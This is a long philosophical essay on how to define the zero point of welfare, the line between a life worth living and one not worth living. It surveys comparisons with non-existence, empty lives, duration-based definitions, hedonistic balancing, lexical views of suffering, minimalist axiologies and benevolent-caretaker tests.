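Taken most literally, "better than nothing" means that a woman's life is good if living it is better for her than never having existed. The philosopher John Broome argues that living cannot be better for anyone than never having existed. If it were better for her, never having existed would have been worse for her, but then she would never have existed for it to be worse for.

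Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that Broome's conclusion does not follow. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so we can compare two of them even though only one is actual, but the person has to exist. The woman does exist, so her life can be better for her than never having lived. If she had never existed, neither state would have been better or worse for her.

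To rescue the argument, Broome could appeal to Bykvist's proposed principle that a comparison which holds for someone must hold whichever of the two outcomes comes about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this seems obvious only because we usually compare two outcomes in which the person exists. The matching principle for preferences is false, because the woman may prefer her life to never having lived, even though she would have had no preferences if she had never lived.

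If nothing has value for people who do not exist, as Bykvist argues in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, we still need to explain what could make existence better for someone than never existing. The philosopher Melinda Roberts assigns people who never exist a welfare level of zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this is nonsense, since nobody can have a level of well-being without existing. Instead, they deny that "better for" always compares levels of welfare. On their proposal, one outcome is better for a person than another if her guardian angel would prefer it for her sake. The angel prefers that the person exist if her life would have positive welfare, and that she never exist if it would have negative welfare.

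The angel makes sense of the comparison with non-existence but cannot be used to locate zero welfare, because she has to know whether a life has positive or negative welfare before she can form her preference. The account is also circular if "for her sake" means "out of concern for what is better for her". If the phrase has some independent meaning, the angel might want things for her charge that are not good for her. For example, grieving at other people's suffering may make somebody a better person without doing her any good, and the angel might want her to be that person. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that a circular account can still be informative.

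Those who defend comparing existence with non-existence have a further reason to do so. Many people think that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Suppose we must choose between a future in which one group of people has excellent lives and a future in which a different group has hellish lives. If existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing, the first future is better for nobody, so on this principle it is not better. Accepting the comparison with non-existence avoids that result, but so does giving up the principle. In *On the value of coming into existence*, Holtug (2001) accepts the comparison and also suggests that in some sense a person can be harmed by not coming into existence.

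Brown objects that a definition of a good life should not depend on this dispute. He imagines Annabelle, who has a wretched life and resents her parents for conceiving her. It seems coherent to say that her life is bad but that her parents did not harm her by creating her, on the ground that an act harms a person only if she would otherwise have had a better life. Without her parents' decision, Annabelle would have had no life. But if we define a bad life as one that is worse for its subject than non-existence, anyone who denies that the two can be compared has to say that no life, including Annabelle's, is good, bad or neutral.

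The preference that matters here is the angel's, so the subject's wish to go on living plays no direct part. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention a simpler proposal, on which a history of the world is better for a person if she prefers it, but dismiss it as plainly unsatisfactory. The difference matters for the being in constant pain, which may want to go on living even though its angel wishes, for its sake, that nobody had created it. The angel would have to give the being's wish some weight only if the right theory of welfare did.

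### More good than bad

Another natural thought is that a life is good if it contains more good than bad. Zero is then the point where the two amounts are equal, which we can define without referring to non-existence.

Brown shows that if we call a life good when it contains more pleasure than pain, and bad when it contains less, a good life can be worse than a bad one. Some hedonists believe that pain counts for more than pleasure. Suppose a life's value is its units of pleasure minus twice its units of pain. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is then worth 12 − 16, or −4, and a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain is worth 1 − 4, or −3. The first life counts as good and the second as bad, yet the first is worse.

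The obvious correction is to compare how good the pleasure is with how bad the pain is. The life (12, 8) then contains 12 units of good and 16 units of bad, so it is bad, as it should be. But this assumes that we can make such comparisons, which Brown thinks sound suspiciously like saying that a brick is more hard than a pillow is soft. We could stipulate that a pleasure outweighs a pain if a life containing just the two of them would be good, but this would be circular, because a good life is what we are trying to define.

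The violinist's preferences about trading migraines against playing may help here, because they give a rate of exchange between the two without depending on any wish to go on living. Measuring the pleasures and pains is a further problem.

The balance definition also requires that a life can be divided into separate goods and bads, but on some theories of welfare it cannot. Suppose one life is better than another if it is rational to prefer it, and it is rational to want more free time if one has friends but less if one has none. Free time is then neither a good nor a bad, and we can evaluate free time and friends only in combination. On such a view, we can rank whole lives but cannot say how much good and how much bad each contains.

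### An empty life

We can avoid weighing pleasure against pain by choosing a particular life as zero and comparing every other life with it. The usual choice is an empty life, which contains nothing good or bad for its subject. With the same formula, *x* − 2*y*, the empty life (0, 0) is worth 0. Both (12, 8) and (1, 2) are worse, so both are bad, and a life such as (5, 2), worth 1, is good. The definition requires only a ranking of lives that includes the empty life.

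Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, examines seven definitions of neutral welfare and finds the comparison with an empty life the most plausible. To get an empty life from an ordinary one, he removes everything good or bad for the person, which leaves only what is neutral. Something in a life is good for the person if the life would have been worse without it, other things being equal, and bad if the life would have been better without it. Health may seem to be an exception, because removing it leaves the person unhealthy, which is bad for her. Arrhenius suggests dividing health into its components. A fever is bad, but a normal body temperature is neither good nor bad, so an empty life can contain it.

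In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) use a similar definition, on which a neutral life is as good for a person as a life without experiences. They agree with Broome that a person can gain by surviving an illness but not by being brought into existence. Their definition is consistent with this because a person who lives without experiences still exists. They distinguish this neutral level from the critical level, which they are willing to set above zero to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

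A life without experiences differs slightly from an empty life. Arrhenius points out that many objective list theorists would consider an unconscious life bad for the person living it, and that this view is not conceptually confused. A life without knowledge or friendship may lack something that matters, even if the person never notices. The definition in terms of good and bad components leaves the question of whether such a life is bad to the theory of welfare.

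### Is an empty life really neutral?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". On his view, a life can be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good, because experience is itself worth having. An empty conscious life would then be good, and zero would be somewhere below it.

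Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues against this by asking how the value of life itself could depend on its length. The simplest answer is that every year adds the same amount. Suppose each year adds 2 units. A 73-year life whose contents are worth −1 a year then comes to 146 − 73, or plus 73. An excellent life of the same length, with contents worth 100 a year, comes to 7,446. But 4,000 years of only neutral, grey experience come to 8,000, so the empty life would be better than the excellent one. The same result follows for any amount added per year if the empty life is long enough.

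Nagel's defender could say instead that every life gets the same amount of value, however long it is. To make the bad life of 73 years just worth living, that amount must be slightly more than 73, say 74. If all the badness of those 73 years were squeezed into a single minute, that minute would be more than 38 million times as bad as an average minute of the longer life. Yet a life consisting of that minute alone would come to plus 1 and, on this view, be worth living.

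A compromise is to let the value of life itself grow with its length but level off. In the formula Lee considers, a life of *t* years gets *ct*/(*t* + *n*), where *c* is the maximum and *n* is the number of years it takes to reach half of it. If *n* is 73 and *c* is 148, the bad life of 73 years still gets 74 and is just worth living. A good life of the same length, with contents worth plus 1 a year, comes to 147. The value of an empty life approaches 148 as it gets longer, so a long enough empty life is still slightly better than the good one. A life of one year gets 2, so it is worth living even if its contents are worth −1.9, which is almost twice as bad per year as the contents of the bad life.

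Nagel's defender can make the endless grey life less valuable by lowering *n*. If *n* is 10, *c* has to be about 84, well below 147, to keep the bad life just above zero. But a one-year life then gets about 7.6 units, so it would be worth living even if that year were more than seven times as bad as a year of the bad life. Lee thinks every value of *n* has unacceptable results in one direction or the other.

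A defender could also make the value of life itself depend on how many good things a life contains. Life itself would then add no value to an empty life or a minute of torment. Lee replies that it's unclear why we should attribute this value to life itself rather than to the good things. Nor does it help to say that the value of life cannot be compared with the value of what it contains. Life itself could not then make up for a bad balance, and the view was attractive only because it explained how it could.

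Lee's argument is strong evidence that an empty life isn't good, but it doesn't show that an empty life isn't bad. Lee sets aside the view that it is bad as a non-starter. Wolf (2004), in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, comes closer to holding that view. He denies that a neutral life is a dull one with nothing pleasurable or painful in it, because he thinks a boring life is bad. If he is right about dull lives, that may be because boredom is unpleasant, in which case a life of boredom isn't empty. Brown argues that anyone who thinks a life is bad must think it contains something bad, even if that is only the absence of pleasure. Anyone who counts that absence as bad needs a way to measure it, which is hard.

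Wolf also rejects indifference to suicide or death as a mark of the neutral level, because people who fear death will prefer to live until their lives are very bad. He asks us to imagine knowing that any child we conceived would always be only just well enough off not to kill herself. Most people would regard that as a strong reason not to conceive her. He proposes a higher line. A life is marginally good if, knowing that someone else's child would live at that level, you would not think concern for the child gave the parents a reason against having it. Wolf specifies someone else's child because parents may want far more for their own than a marginally good life.

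Raising the line makes the Repugnant Conclusion less repugnant, since the people in the vast population are then fairly well off. It also makes more lives count as bad, which is a particular problem for Wolf. He gives preventing misery priority over promoting happiness, so he has to say that an empty world is better than any world containing even one marginally bad life. The higher the line, the more worlds he has to rank below an empty one. Wolf also suggests setting the neutral level at the point where the Repugnant Conclusion stops seeming repugnant. Anyone who did that could no longer use the Repugnant Conclusion to test a population theory, because they would have chosen the neutral level to make the conclusion acceptable.

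None of these versions relies on whether the subject wants to go on living. Wolf considers an onlooker's attitude towards a child who may not exist yet. In an earlier statement that Arrhenius quotes, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson say that a fully informed, selfish and rational person whose welfare is below neutrality prefers not to have any of her experiences. This preference differs from an ordinary wish to go on because it covers the past as well as the future and is meant to track how good her life is. Arrhenius explains that a wish to go on would be the wrong test because a person considering whether to continue may ignore pain from her early childhood, which is over but still counts towards her life as a whole.

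Defining the line by comparison with an empty life does not settle whether the subject's wish to exist counts, because that depends on the theory of welfare. Imagine a being that has no feelings but wants to exist, with strength *s*. A hedonist would call its life empty and therefore neutral, but a preference theorist who counts the wish would say the life contains a satisfied desire and is worth +*s*.

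### Whether a longer life would be better

A definition could also compare a life with the same life ending earlier. Write *v*(*t*) for the value the life would have had if it had ended at time *t*, and *v*(*T*) for its value when it actually ends, at time *T*. The rest of the life is worth living, as seen from time *t*, if *v*(*T*) is greater than *v*(*t*). This compares the life with and without its remaining part, as we might compare chips with and without vinegar.

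To evaluate the whole life, we make the comparison earlier and earlier. A day-old child has nearly her whole life ahead of her, and a second-old child has even more of it. The baseline is therefore the value that *v*(*t*) approaches as *t* shrinks towards zero. A life is good if it ends above that value and bad if it ends below it. Brown calls this the limit definition and traces it to a book by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson.

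The definition compares a life with a shorter one, at different times, to judge whether it was worth continuing and whether it was worth starting. The woman who spent forty years in captivity then had thirty good years. Her life had a value of −100 when she escaped and −60 when she died, so it was worth continuing at forty. As we shorten her life towards nothing, its value approaches 0. Since −60 is below 0, her life was not worth starting.

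On most theories, *v*(*t*) is a running total, not a measure of how the person is doing at time *t*. Brown compares a hare that builds up a lead and then tires with a tortoise that gradually catches up. In the second half of the race the tortoise is running faster, but the hare has still covered more ground. Similarly, a life of constant pain that slowly eases is improving in that each year is less bad than the last. But its running total still falls every year, so a shorter life would have been better for the person, and the definition correctly implies that the life is bad.

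Broome has suggested a related definition, which Brown calls the flatline definition. It compares a life with one whose value would be the same whenever it ended. This makes the dispute about empty lives easier to state. Suppose someone will spend her whole life in a coma. If it makes no difference to her whether the coma lasts one year or fifty, her life is flat and therefore neutral. If fifty years would be worse for her than one, the value of her life falls as it gets longer, and the life is bad. On Nagel's view, a long life of empty conscious experience is better than a short one, so the value of such a life rises as it gets longer.

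These definitions can sound like the self-assessment tests, but they depend on whether more life would be better for a person, which is a different question from whether she wants it. The adolescent whose boyfriend has left her may not want to live, although more life would be much better for her. The man in constant pain wants to live until his daughter has finished school, although more life may be worse for him. The limit definition uses only what would be better for the person. It could hardly use her wishes about continuing, because the comparison that fixes the value of a whole life is made at the very beginning of that life, when a human being has no such wishes.

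### Why no definition by duration suits every theory

Definitions by duration have a problem of their own, which is that a life can count as neutral and still be better than one that counts as good. Brown describes one life whose value rises steadily from 0 to 1 and another whose value is 2 however long it lasts. On the limit definition, the first life is good because it ends higher than it began, and the second is neutral because its value doesn't change. Yet the second life is better, since 2 is more than 1.

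The engineered being can raise the same problem. Suppose its wish to exist adds 70 to its life's value once, from the first moment, and its frustrations then subtract 60 over its life. The limit definition implies that this life is bad because its value falls from 70 to 10, and the life would still be bad whatever strength the maker gave the wish. But a mildly pleasant life that rises from 0 to 5 is good on the same definition, although the theory of welfare ranks it below the being's life. A preference theorist therefore cannot accept both the score and the definition. If the wish instead adds a little value each day the being is alive, the life's value rises from 0 to 10 and the life counts as good. So the definition discounts a wish that adds the same amount to a life of any length, but not one that keeps adding value as the life goes on.

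Brown proves that no formula can work for every theory of welfare. He requires a definition to set exactly one zero point and to depend only on the relative values of lives and on which lives are shortened versions of which, not on the arbitrary numbers of the original scale.

To see why this is impossible, suppose there is a flat life at every whole number, positive and negative. Now add 1 to every value. This only relabels the scale, so it can't change which lives are good. But the pattern of values is also unchanged, with each life moved up one place. The life that was at 3 is now where the life at 4 was, so both must have the same status, whether good, bad or neutral. Repeating the step shows that all the lives share that status. They can't all be neutral, because they are not equally good. They can't all be good or all be bad either, because the values continue forever in both directions,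 so zero can't be below or above all of them.

Brown therefore applies the definition only to theories of welfare on which all lives converge, meaning that their values approach the same starting point as we make them shorter. This is plausible for most purposes, since two lives of eighty seconds presumably cannot differ enormously in value the way two lives of eighty years can. Convergence rules out both the pair of lives that start at 0 and 2 and the fixed bonus for the engineered being.

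Convergence alone does not quite fix zero. For example, lives might all start at 0 and each rise to a different value in the series a quarter, a half, 1, 2, 4 and so on, which continues without end in both directions. Doubling every value leaves the pattern unchanged, so all the lives must again have the same status. This time we can call them all good, but then 0 or any negative number could serve as the neutral value. Brown suggests either choosing the highest candidate, which is the common starting point, or requiring at least one flat life, whose value is then zero. If the lives converge and at least one is flat, the limit and flatline definitions agree.

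The restriction excludes some theories of welfare, including average hedonism, on which a life is as good as its average balance of pleasure over pain. Suppose one life has a constant 9 units of pleasure a year and another a constant 5. Shortening either life leaves its average unchanged, so both count as neutral, although the first is better and an average hedonist would call both good. Average hedonism also has problems of its own. If a life contains 10 units of pain a year in its first half and 6 in its second, its average rises from −10 to −8, so an average hedonist has to say that the miserable second half made the life better.

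Convergence also excludes theories that give weight to features shared by every shortened version of a life. Brown's example is a woman who would rather not have been conceived through sexual assault, even if she never found out. However much we shorten her life, it begins with the same conception, so her preference keeps the same weight. Someone who wants to use the definition could reply that such a preference is not really about her life. Brown thinks this reply is plausible here but may not work for every such feature.

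John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied raises the same difficulty, if he meant that every human life is better than every pig's. Brown thinks he more likely meant that humans can have higher pleasures. These pleasures accumulate as a life goes on, so the theory can satisfy convergence.

A hedonist who adds up pleasures and pains can accept the restriction without giving anything up. So can someone who thinks that merely existing is slightly bad and subtracts a fixed amount for each year of life, because that amount also shrinks to nothing as the life gets shorter. The restriction is hardest to accept for a theorist who judges whole lives by preferences that do not divide into separate goods and bads, counts preferences about features such as the circumstances of conception, and denies that existence can be better or worse for anyone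 than non-existence. None of the definitions fits that theory. The theorist would have to find another definition, treat the difference between good and bad lives as basic, or do population ethics without a zero point, which means giving up the Total View.

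## Can the balance of pleasure and pain draw the line?

A hedonist who adds up pleasures and pains does not have to make that choice. On her theory, a life with neither is at zero, and a life is worth living if its pleasure outweighs its pain, whatever the person living it wants.

Judging a life by its balance of pleasure and pain gives the right answer for the being in constant pain. Suppose it feels 40 units of pain a day and no pleasure. Every day scores minus 40, whether its wish to exist has a strength of 50, 70 or 1,140, because the wish does not change how the day feels. Its life is therefore not worth continuing. By the same measure, the life of Adams's willing animal is worth continuing if its next year would be pleasant, even though the animal wants to be eaten.

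Hedonism also explains why satisfying the addict's cravings, or Hemmerich's desire about Euler's identity, seemed to do no good in itself. A hedonist will say that satisfying these desires could have made either life better only by bringing pleasure.

The theory could still depend on the subject's preferences, either in its account of what pleasure is or in how much pleasure it takes to make up for a given amount of pain.

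### What makes an experience pleasant

Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic value*, argues that pleasant experiences are pleasant in themselves, so their importance does not come from the subject's motives or attitudes. A person wants to be rid of a headache because it hurts, and it would hurt even if she had no view about it. If this is right, hedonism can do without the subject's attitudes.

The main difficulty is still that very different pleasures do not seem to share a feeling. The philosopher Roger Crisp answers that pleasures may be different ways of feeling good, just as red and blue are different ways of being coloured. Ben Bramble answers that the shared feeling may be spread through an experience in many small amounts that people seldom notice. Both answers are possible but hard to test, because if someone looks inward and fails to find the feeling, its defenders can reply that it is too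 general or too faint to pick out.

Other philosophers define pleasure by an attitude. Fred Feldman holds that the basic kind of pleasure is being pleased about something, and that a sensation is a pleasure if the subject is pleased to be having it. Heathwood holds that the subject must want the sensation for its own sake while having it. Hooker defines pleasures as experiences that people find attractive solely because of what they are like. On all of these views, hedonism depends on some of the subject's attitudes.

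A person can enjoy an experience without wishing to go on existing, as the man absorbed in a quartet showed. Even a patient who has decided to die this week may enjoy a peach at lunch. The being in pain is the reverse case, since it wants to exist but is having no experience that it wants for how it feels. Wanting to taste a peach does not involve wanting to exist, even though nobody can taste one without existing, because people do not want everything that their wants require. A man who wants relief from a toothache does not want the toothache, though he could not have the relief without it.

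A maker could try to exploit these accounts by installing the attitude that makes an experience pleasant. On Heathwood's view, if the maker causes the being to want its burning sensation for its own sake, and removes its desire for the sensation to stop, the sensation is no longer a pain. This seems acceptable, since plenty of people enjoy the burn of chillies. The change would end the being's suffering, whereas the installed wish to exist left that suffering unchanged.

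Feldman's view lets in the subject's wish to exist more easily, because a person can be pleased about any fact, including the fact that she exists, and being pleased need not involve any feeling. If the being in pain is pleased to exist with an intensity of 70 and its sensations count for minus 40, its balance is plus 30, and what is in effect a wish to exist has made it positive. A hedonist who wants to exclude that wish should count only attitudes to what experiences are like, as Heathwood's and Hooker's definitions do.

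### How much pleasure makes up for a pain

Pleasure and pain have no obvious unit in common, so people usually infer from choices a rate like the violinist's, three days of playing for one of migraine. Finding such a rate without choices would require a unit for each, a neutral point between them, and a reason to equate a given amount of one with a given amount of the other.

The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice might serve as a unit. Suppose playing is 12 noticeable steps above neutral for the violinist, and a migraine is 12 steps below. A day of playing still might not cancel a day of migraine, because a step down may matter more than a step up. The most obvious evidence of how much more it matters is her willingness to accept days of migraine in exchange for days of playing.

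How heavily pain counts against pleasure can decide whether a life is worth living, so two hedonists could agree about how much of each every hour of a life contains and still disagree about whether it was worth starting. If pain counts *k* times as much as pleasure, a life with 30 units of pleasure and 20 of pain is worth 30 − 20*k*. That is 10 if they count equally, −10 if pain counts double and −30 at the violinist's rate of three. An empty life is worth zero whatever the rate, but as *k* rises, a life with pain in it needs more pleasure to be as good as an empty one. If its pleasant and painful hours are equally intense, the pleasant ones must make up more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the total for the life to be better than an empty one. That fraction is a half at equal weights, two thirds if pain counts double and three quarters at the violinist's rate.

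The violinist's choices may not reveal the rate accurately, because she may forget between attacks how bad the migraines are, or accept them out of loyalty to her orchestra. If there is a fact about how much pleasure makes up for her pain, her choices are fallible evidence of it. If there isn't, her preference determines the rate, and then a maker could install that preference.

While the being in pain has no pleasure at all, its balance is negative at any exchange rate. But suppose its maker gives it one pleasant minute a day, leaves it in equally intense pain for the other 1,439, and builds it so that it would accept up to 1,500 minutes of such pain for one such minute of pleasure. At that rate, its daily pleasure outweighs its pain by the equivalent of 61 minutes of pain. A hedonist will want to say that the being is wrong about how much its pleasant minute is worth, but she can say so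 only if there is a fact about the rate that the being's choices do not determine. Anyone who denies that there is such a fact still faces the design problem, because the maker can make the being's life count as worth living by setting its exchange rate instead of giving it a wish to exist.

### Are ordinary lives close to neutral?

The rate matters most for lives in which pleasure and pain nearly cancel out, and these may include many of our own. Ryberg (2004) argues in *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living* that even privileged people often live close to the neutral level, because much of their time is neither pleasant nor unpleasant and, in the rest, the good experiences don't outweigh the bad by much. He thinks much the same biases that Benatar cites lead people to overestimate how far above neutral they are.

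Ryberg concludes that a life barely worth living is not very different from an ordinary privileged one. Unlike Benatar, he does not conclude that most lives are bad. His view makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept, and he had already suggested in *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?* (1996) that it was acceptable.

The exchange rate between pleasure and pain could determine whether a life's balance is positive or negative. Suppose someone's waking day has eleven neutral hours, three pleasant ones and two unpleasant ones, and the pleasant and unpleasant hours are equally intense. The day is worth plus one pleasant hour if pleasure and pain count equally, and minus one if pain counts double. Over 73 years of such days, the total would be plus 26,645 hours on the first weighting and minus 26,645 on the second.

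It is hard to find out what real days are like. Metzinger (2017), in *Suffering*, describes small pilot studies in Mainz in which philosophy students received ten signals a day, at random times, for a week. At each signal, they decided whether they would take the moment just before it into a life after death. Students could reject a moment because it was dull rather than bad, so the number of rejected moments would not show how many were bad.

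A natural objection to Ryberg is that people prefer being conscious to being unconscious. Most people would refuse a pill that knocked them out for an ordinary afternoon, which suggests that ordinary afternoons are well above zero. Ryberg replies that this preference often comes from biological drives and a habit of thinking in terms of goals, rather than from an assessment of net happiness. Someone might refuse the pill because she has an essay to finish, not because she expects to enjoy finishing it. He says the same about two other apparent signs of a large surplus of happiness, the harm people see in premature death and the facts about suicide.

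The reply weakens the evidence that ordinary lives are far above zero, but it does not show that they are close to zero, because people can also have drives and goals while enjoying themselves. It would be more informative to ask about an afternoon when the person had nothing to do and would lose nothing by missing it. Even then, she might refuse the pill because she thinks experience is good in itself, as Nagel did. Lee gives strong reasons to doubt that view. The weaker claim that nothing is good or bad for a creature without experiences is easier to defend. Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, describes a strong intuition that this is true of zombies, which behave just as we do but have no experiences. Hedonism fits this intuition without making consciousness itself a good, since zombies feel neither pleasure nor pain.

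In *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, Thomas Søbirk Petersen criticises a similar argument by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö. Petersen imagines a privileged man who loses an arm and has to give up golf and tennis. The man takes up chess and darts, but they do not come close to making up for the loss. His life is much worse, yet presumably still worth living, so it must have been well above zero before the accident.

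Tännsjö answers that members of a disabled people's organisation have told him their lives were no worse than before once they had adapted. Petersen doubts that this is true of everyone. He taught philosophy for a year at a day centre for people with mental illness, and everyone he talked to there said that their lives were worth living with treatment, though significantly worse than before they became ill. This is evidence against Tännsjö's claim, but Ryberg could reply that the people at the centre may have overestimated how good their lives were after falling ill, just as he thinks healthy people overestimate how good theirs are.

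Petersen also points out that "barely worth living" could mean that each day is barely above neutral or that the whole life is. The 73-year life, with pleasure and pain counted equally, is barely worth living by the day, but its 26,645 pleasant hours add up to a substantial total. A life barely worth living as a whole might be neutral except for one good moment, and few privileged people live like that. So even if Ryberg is right about our days, a hedonist can still hold that long lives are well worth starting, provided pain doesn't count much more than pleasure.

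### Suffering that no pleasure can offset

Karl Popper rejected the assumption made so far, that enough pleasure can make up for any pain. In the passages that Wolf quotes, Popper denies that degrees of pain are negative degrees of pleasure, and says that from the moral point of view pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially another person's pain. Wolf builds on this to argue that adding happy people to the world is not an appropriate response to the misery of existing people. Wolf's argument is compatible with balancing pleasure and pain within one life, since the person who has the migraines also gets to play.

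Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out a more formal argument about separate people, without endorsing its conclusion. It takes the zero point for granted. Call a life a little below zero a lousy life, and a life of extreme agony a tortured life. The argument has two main premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
2. However many good lives we add to a population, and however good they are, the result is worse than before if we also add enough lousy lives.

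Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

A single tortured life is therefore worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of lousy lives. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as one tortured life and *k* lousy ones, which would be at least as good as 2*k* lousy ones. Repeating this step shows that ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten billion times *k* lousy lives, which contradicts the first premise. By the second premise, enough lousy lives outweigh any group of good lives, and one tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives. So no number of good lives can make up for adding one tortured life.

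The conclusion seems to imply that it would be better if nobody else ever existed, because some future people will almost certainly have tortured lives. Mogensen considers several ways to avoid this. Allowing that some populations cannot be ranked helps little, because good lives still cannot make up for some larger number of tortured ones. Letting unaffected people influence the ranking would mean, as Parfit complained, that research into ancient Egypt could bear on whether to have children now. Someone who rejects the first premise will probably have to accept that enough lousy lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony.

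The other possibility is to reject the second premise and say that some lives are good enough to make up for any number of lousy ones. One theory that allows this gives each life a pair of numbers, one for deep matters such as autonomy or meaning and one for trivial ones, with the first number taking priority. An excellent life at (1, 0) and *n* lousy lives at (0, −1) add up to (1, −*n*), which ranks above (0, 0) however large *n* is. A hedonist could use this theory only if some pleasures counted as deep, as Mill's higher pleasures might.

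A parallel argument applies directly to the balance within one life. Suppose that an hour of torture is worse than any number of pinpricks, and that enough pinpricks can outweigh any amount of pleasure. Given the same background assumptions, no amount of pleasure can make up for the hour of torture, so a life that includes such an hour is not worth starting, even if it also includes eighty wonderful years.

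It is hard to believe that no amount of good in a life could offset extreme suffering. Many people would accept an hour of agony, such as surgery without an anaesthetic, for decades of good life, though fear of death may explain some of their willingness. The assumptions behind the view are also less secure within a life than between separate people, because one part of a life can affect the significance of another. But it is also hard to believe that enough bliss can offset any amount of suffering, given the Center for Reducing Suffering's example of "rollercoaster lives", which contain unbearable suffering and slightly more than enough bliss to balance it. If pleasure and pain count equally, a life with 1,001 units of bliss and 1,000 of suffering is exactly as good as a mild life with 1 unit of pleasure and no suffering. If pain counts double, the rollercoaster life is as good as the mild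 one once it has 2,001 units of bliss.

### Views on which no life is above zero

A more radical view is that pleasure has no positive value to set against pain. Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, defends a family of theories on which things are better only to the extent that they contain less of something bad. Antifrustrationism counts frustrated preferences as bad, tranquilism counts cravings, and the Epicurean version counts disturbances. Some Epicureans understand bliss as the complete absence of anything unpleasant, so on their view a wholly untroubled person has as much bliss as anyone can.

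One attraction of these theories is that they don't require a theorist to decide how much pleasure offsets a given pain. On these theories, a concert is valuable if it relieves boredom or grief, so the theorist can ask how much of either it relieves. The theorist must still weigh a short, sharp pain against a long, dull one.

The drawback is that no life is above zero. Ajantaival reports Ryberg and Arrhenius's objection to Fehige's version. On that version, a year with every preference satisfied has the same welfare as a century with every preference satisfied. It has more welfare than a century with all but one satisfied, and that century is not worth living. Ajantaival replies that the example requires us to imagine lives with no effects on anyone else, which we are not used to doing when we judge intuitively. Real people relieve each other's suffering, so the century could be far more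 valuable overall than the year. He argues that a life can be worth living for its effects on others, even if nothing it contains has positive value.

A nurse who relieves a great deal of pain has a valuable life in that sense, but it may not be good *for her*, as with the soldier who throws himself on a grenade. On a welfare-based criterion, minimalism still implies that the best possible life is only neutral.

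Hooker tests whether pleasure is good in itself by comparing two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more innocent pleasure. That life seems better for the person living it, and Hooker argues that the extra pleasure is the best explanation, because it need not bring any achievement, knowledge or friendship with it. A minimalist will suspect that we are imagining the person in the other life as slightly bored or restless, but we can stipulate that they aren't. Someone who dozes contentedly through an afternoon may be as untroubled as someone who spends it enjoying a quartet, yet the second afternoon is still plausibly better for the person who has it. If so, some lives can be above zero, and the difficulty of finding an exchange rate between pleasure and pain is not a good enough reason to deny it.

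### Cheap pleasure

A maker who cannot raise a being's welfare score by giving it a wish to go on living can give it pleasure instead. Suppose he builds a being that does nothing but feel a steady, mild pleasure all day, produced by a simple circuit. Hedonism implies that its life is worth living. He could make a million of them at little expense, and on the Total View each one would be an improvement.

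This differs from the old objection because installed pleasure makes the being's days feel good, whereas the installed wish left them exactly as they were. It doesn't matter that the pleasure is artificial or easily produced. Hooker points out that innocent pleasure can come from trivial activities, false beliefs or bodily urges and still benefit the person who feels it. If a surgeon could turn a patient's chronic pain into mild pleasure with a cheap implant, nobody would think the low price made the operation less good for her.

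The example seems more troubling when we compare the being's life with an excellent human life. If the being lives long enough, its total exceeds that of the excellent life, as the drab life's total exceeded that of Parfit's fifty superb years. Crisp raised this problem for hedonism, and Lee remarks that few people think an oyster's long life could be better than an excellent human life. But the problem concerns how hedonism ranks good lives. Someone can hold that the excellent life is better, however long the being lives, and still agree that the being's life is above zero, since it contains something good and nothing bad.

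So a hedonist can accept that easily produced pleasure makes a life worth living, as long as the pleasure is real and the being is not suffering. The result is harder to accept if the maker leaves the suffering in place. Suppose a being is in pain for twenty-three hours a day and then has an hour of bliss 24 times as intense as the pain. If pain and pleasure count equally, the day's total is plus 1. If pain counts double, the total is still above zero if the maker can make the bliss more than 46 times as intense. Giving pain a greater finite weight increases the bliss he needs but doesn't rule out the method.

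This is a rollercoaster life that somebody could mass-produce, and it would be just as disturbing if it arose naturally. To deny that such a life is worth living, a hedonist must hold that some suffering is too bad for any pleasure to offset. She must then accept that one day of such suffering could spoil an otherwise wonderful life. She can judge the life this way without asking whether the being wants to exist.

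## Can a list of objective goods, or a benevolent judge, draw the line?

On Smuts's fifth test, the Pre-Existence Test, a life is worth living if and only if a benevolent caretaker who knew all the facts about it in advance would allow the person to live it. She might refuse to allow a life with twenty-three hours of pain a day and one hour of bliss, even if the pleasure slightly outweighed the pain. Smuts calls a life that she would disallow a life worth avoiding. Because she decides before anyone exists, he compares her refusal to contraception, not infanticide.

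The test is whether a person should have been born, not whether she wishes she had never been born, so it can correct mistakes in self-assessment. The heartbroken adolescent's life passes even if she now thinks it is not worth living, and so does the life of Abraham Lincoln, who Smuts imagines might have thought the same of his own.

Smuts's caretaker cares about more than welfare. A welfare-based criterion needs a narrower caretaker who, much like Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's guardian angel, considers only how good the life would be for the one living it.

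### What to want for a child

Feldman's crib test is a similar attempt to isolate welfare. You look at your baby in the crib and think of everything you want for the child, such as close friends, a good education and an interesting career. According to the test, these things would make the child's life go well. Smuts objects that parents can want the wrong things. He borrows Ben Bradley's example of a parent who hopes her son will be the first person to eat a helicopter. Even reasonable parents want their children to be decent people, whether or not decency benefits the children. Smuts notes that Feldman later backed away from the test.

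In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Stephen Darwall avoids the problem of the strange parent by arguing that something is good for a person if one *should* want it for her sake, insofar as one cares about her. The parent does want her son to eat the helicopter, but nobody who cared about him should want that. Darwall also tries to avoid explaining welfare in terms of itself by treating care as an attitude we can recognise before we know what welfare consists in.

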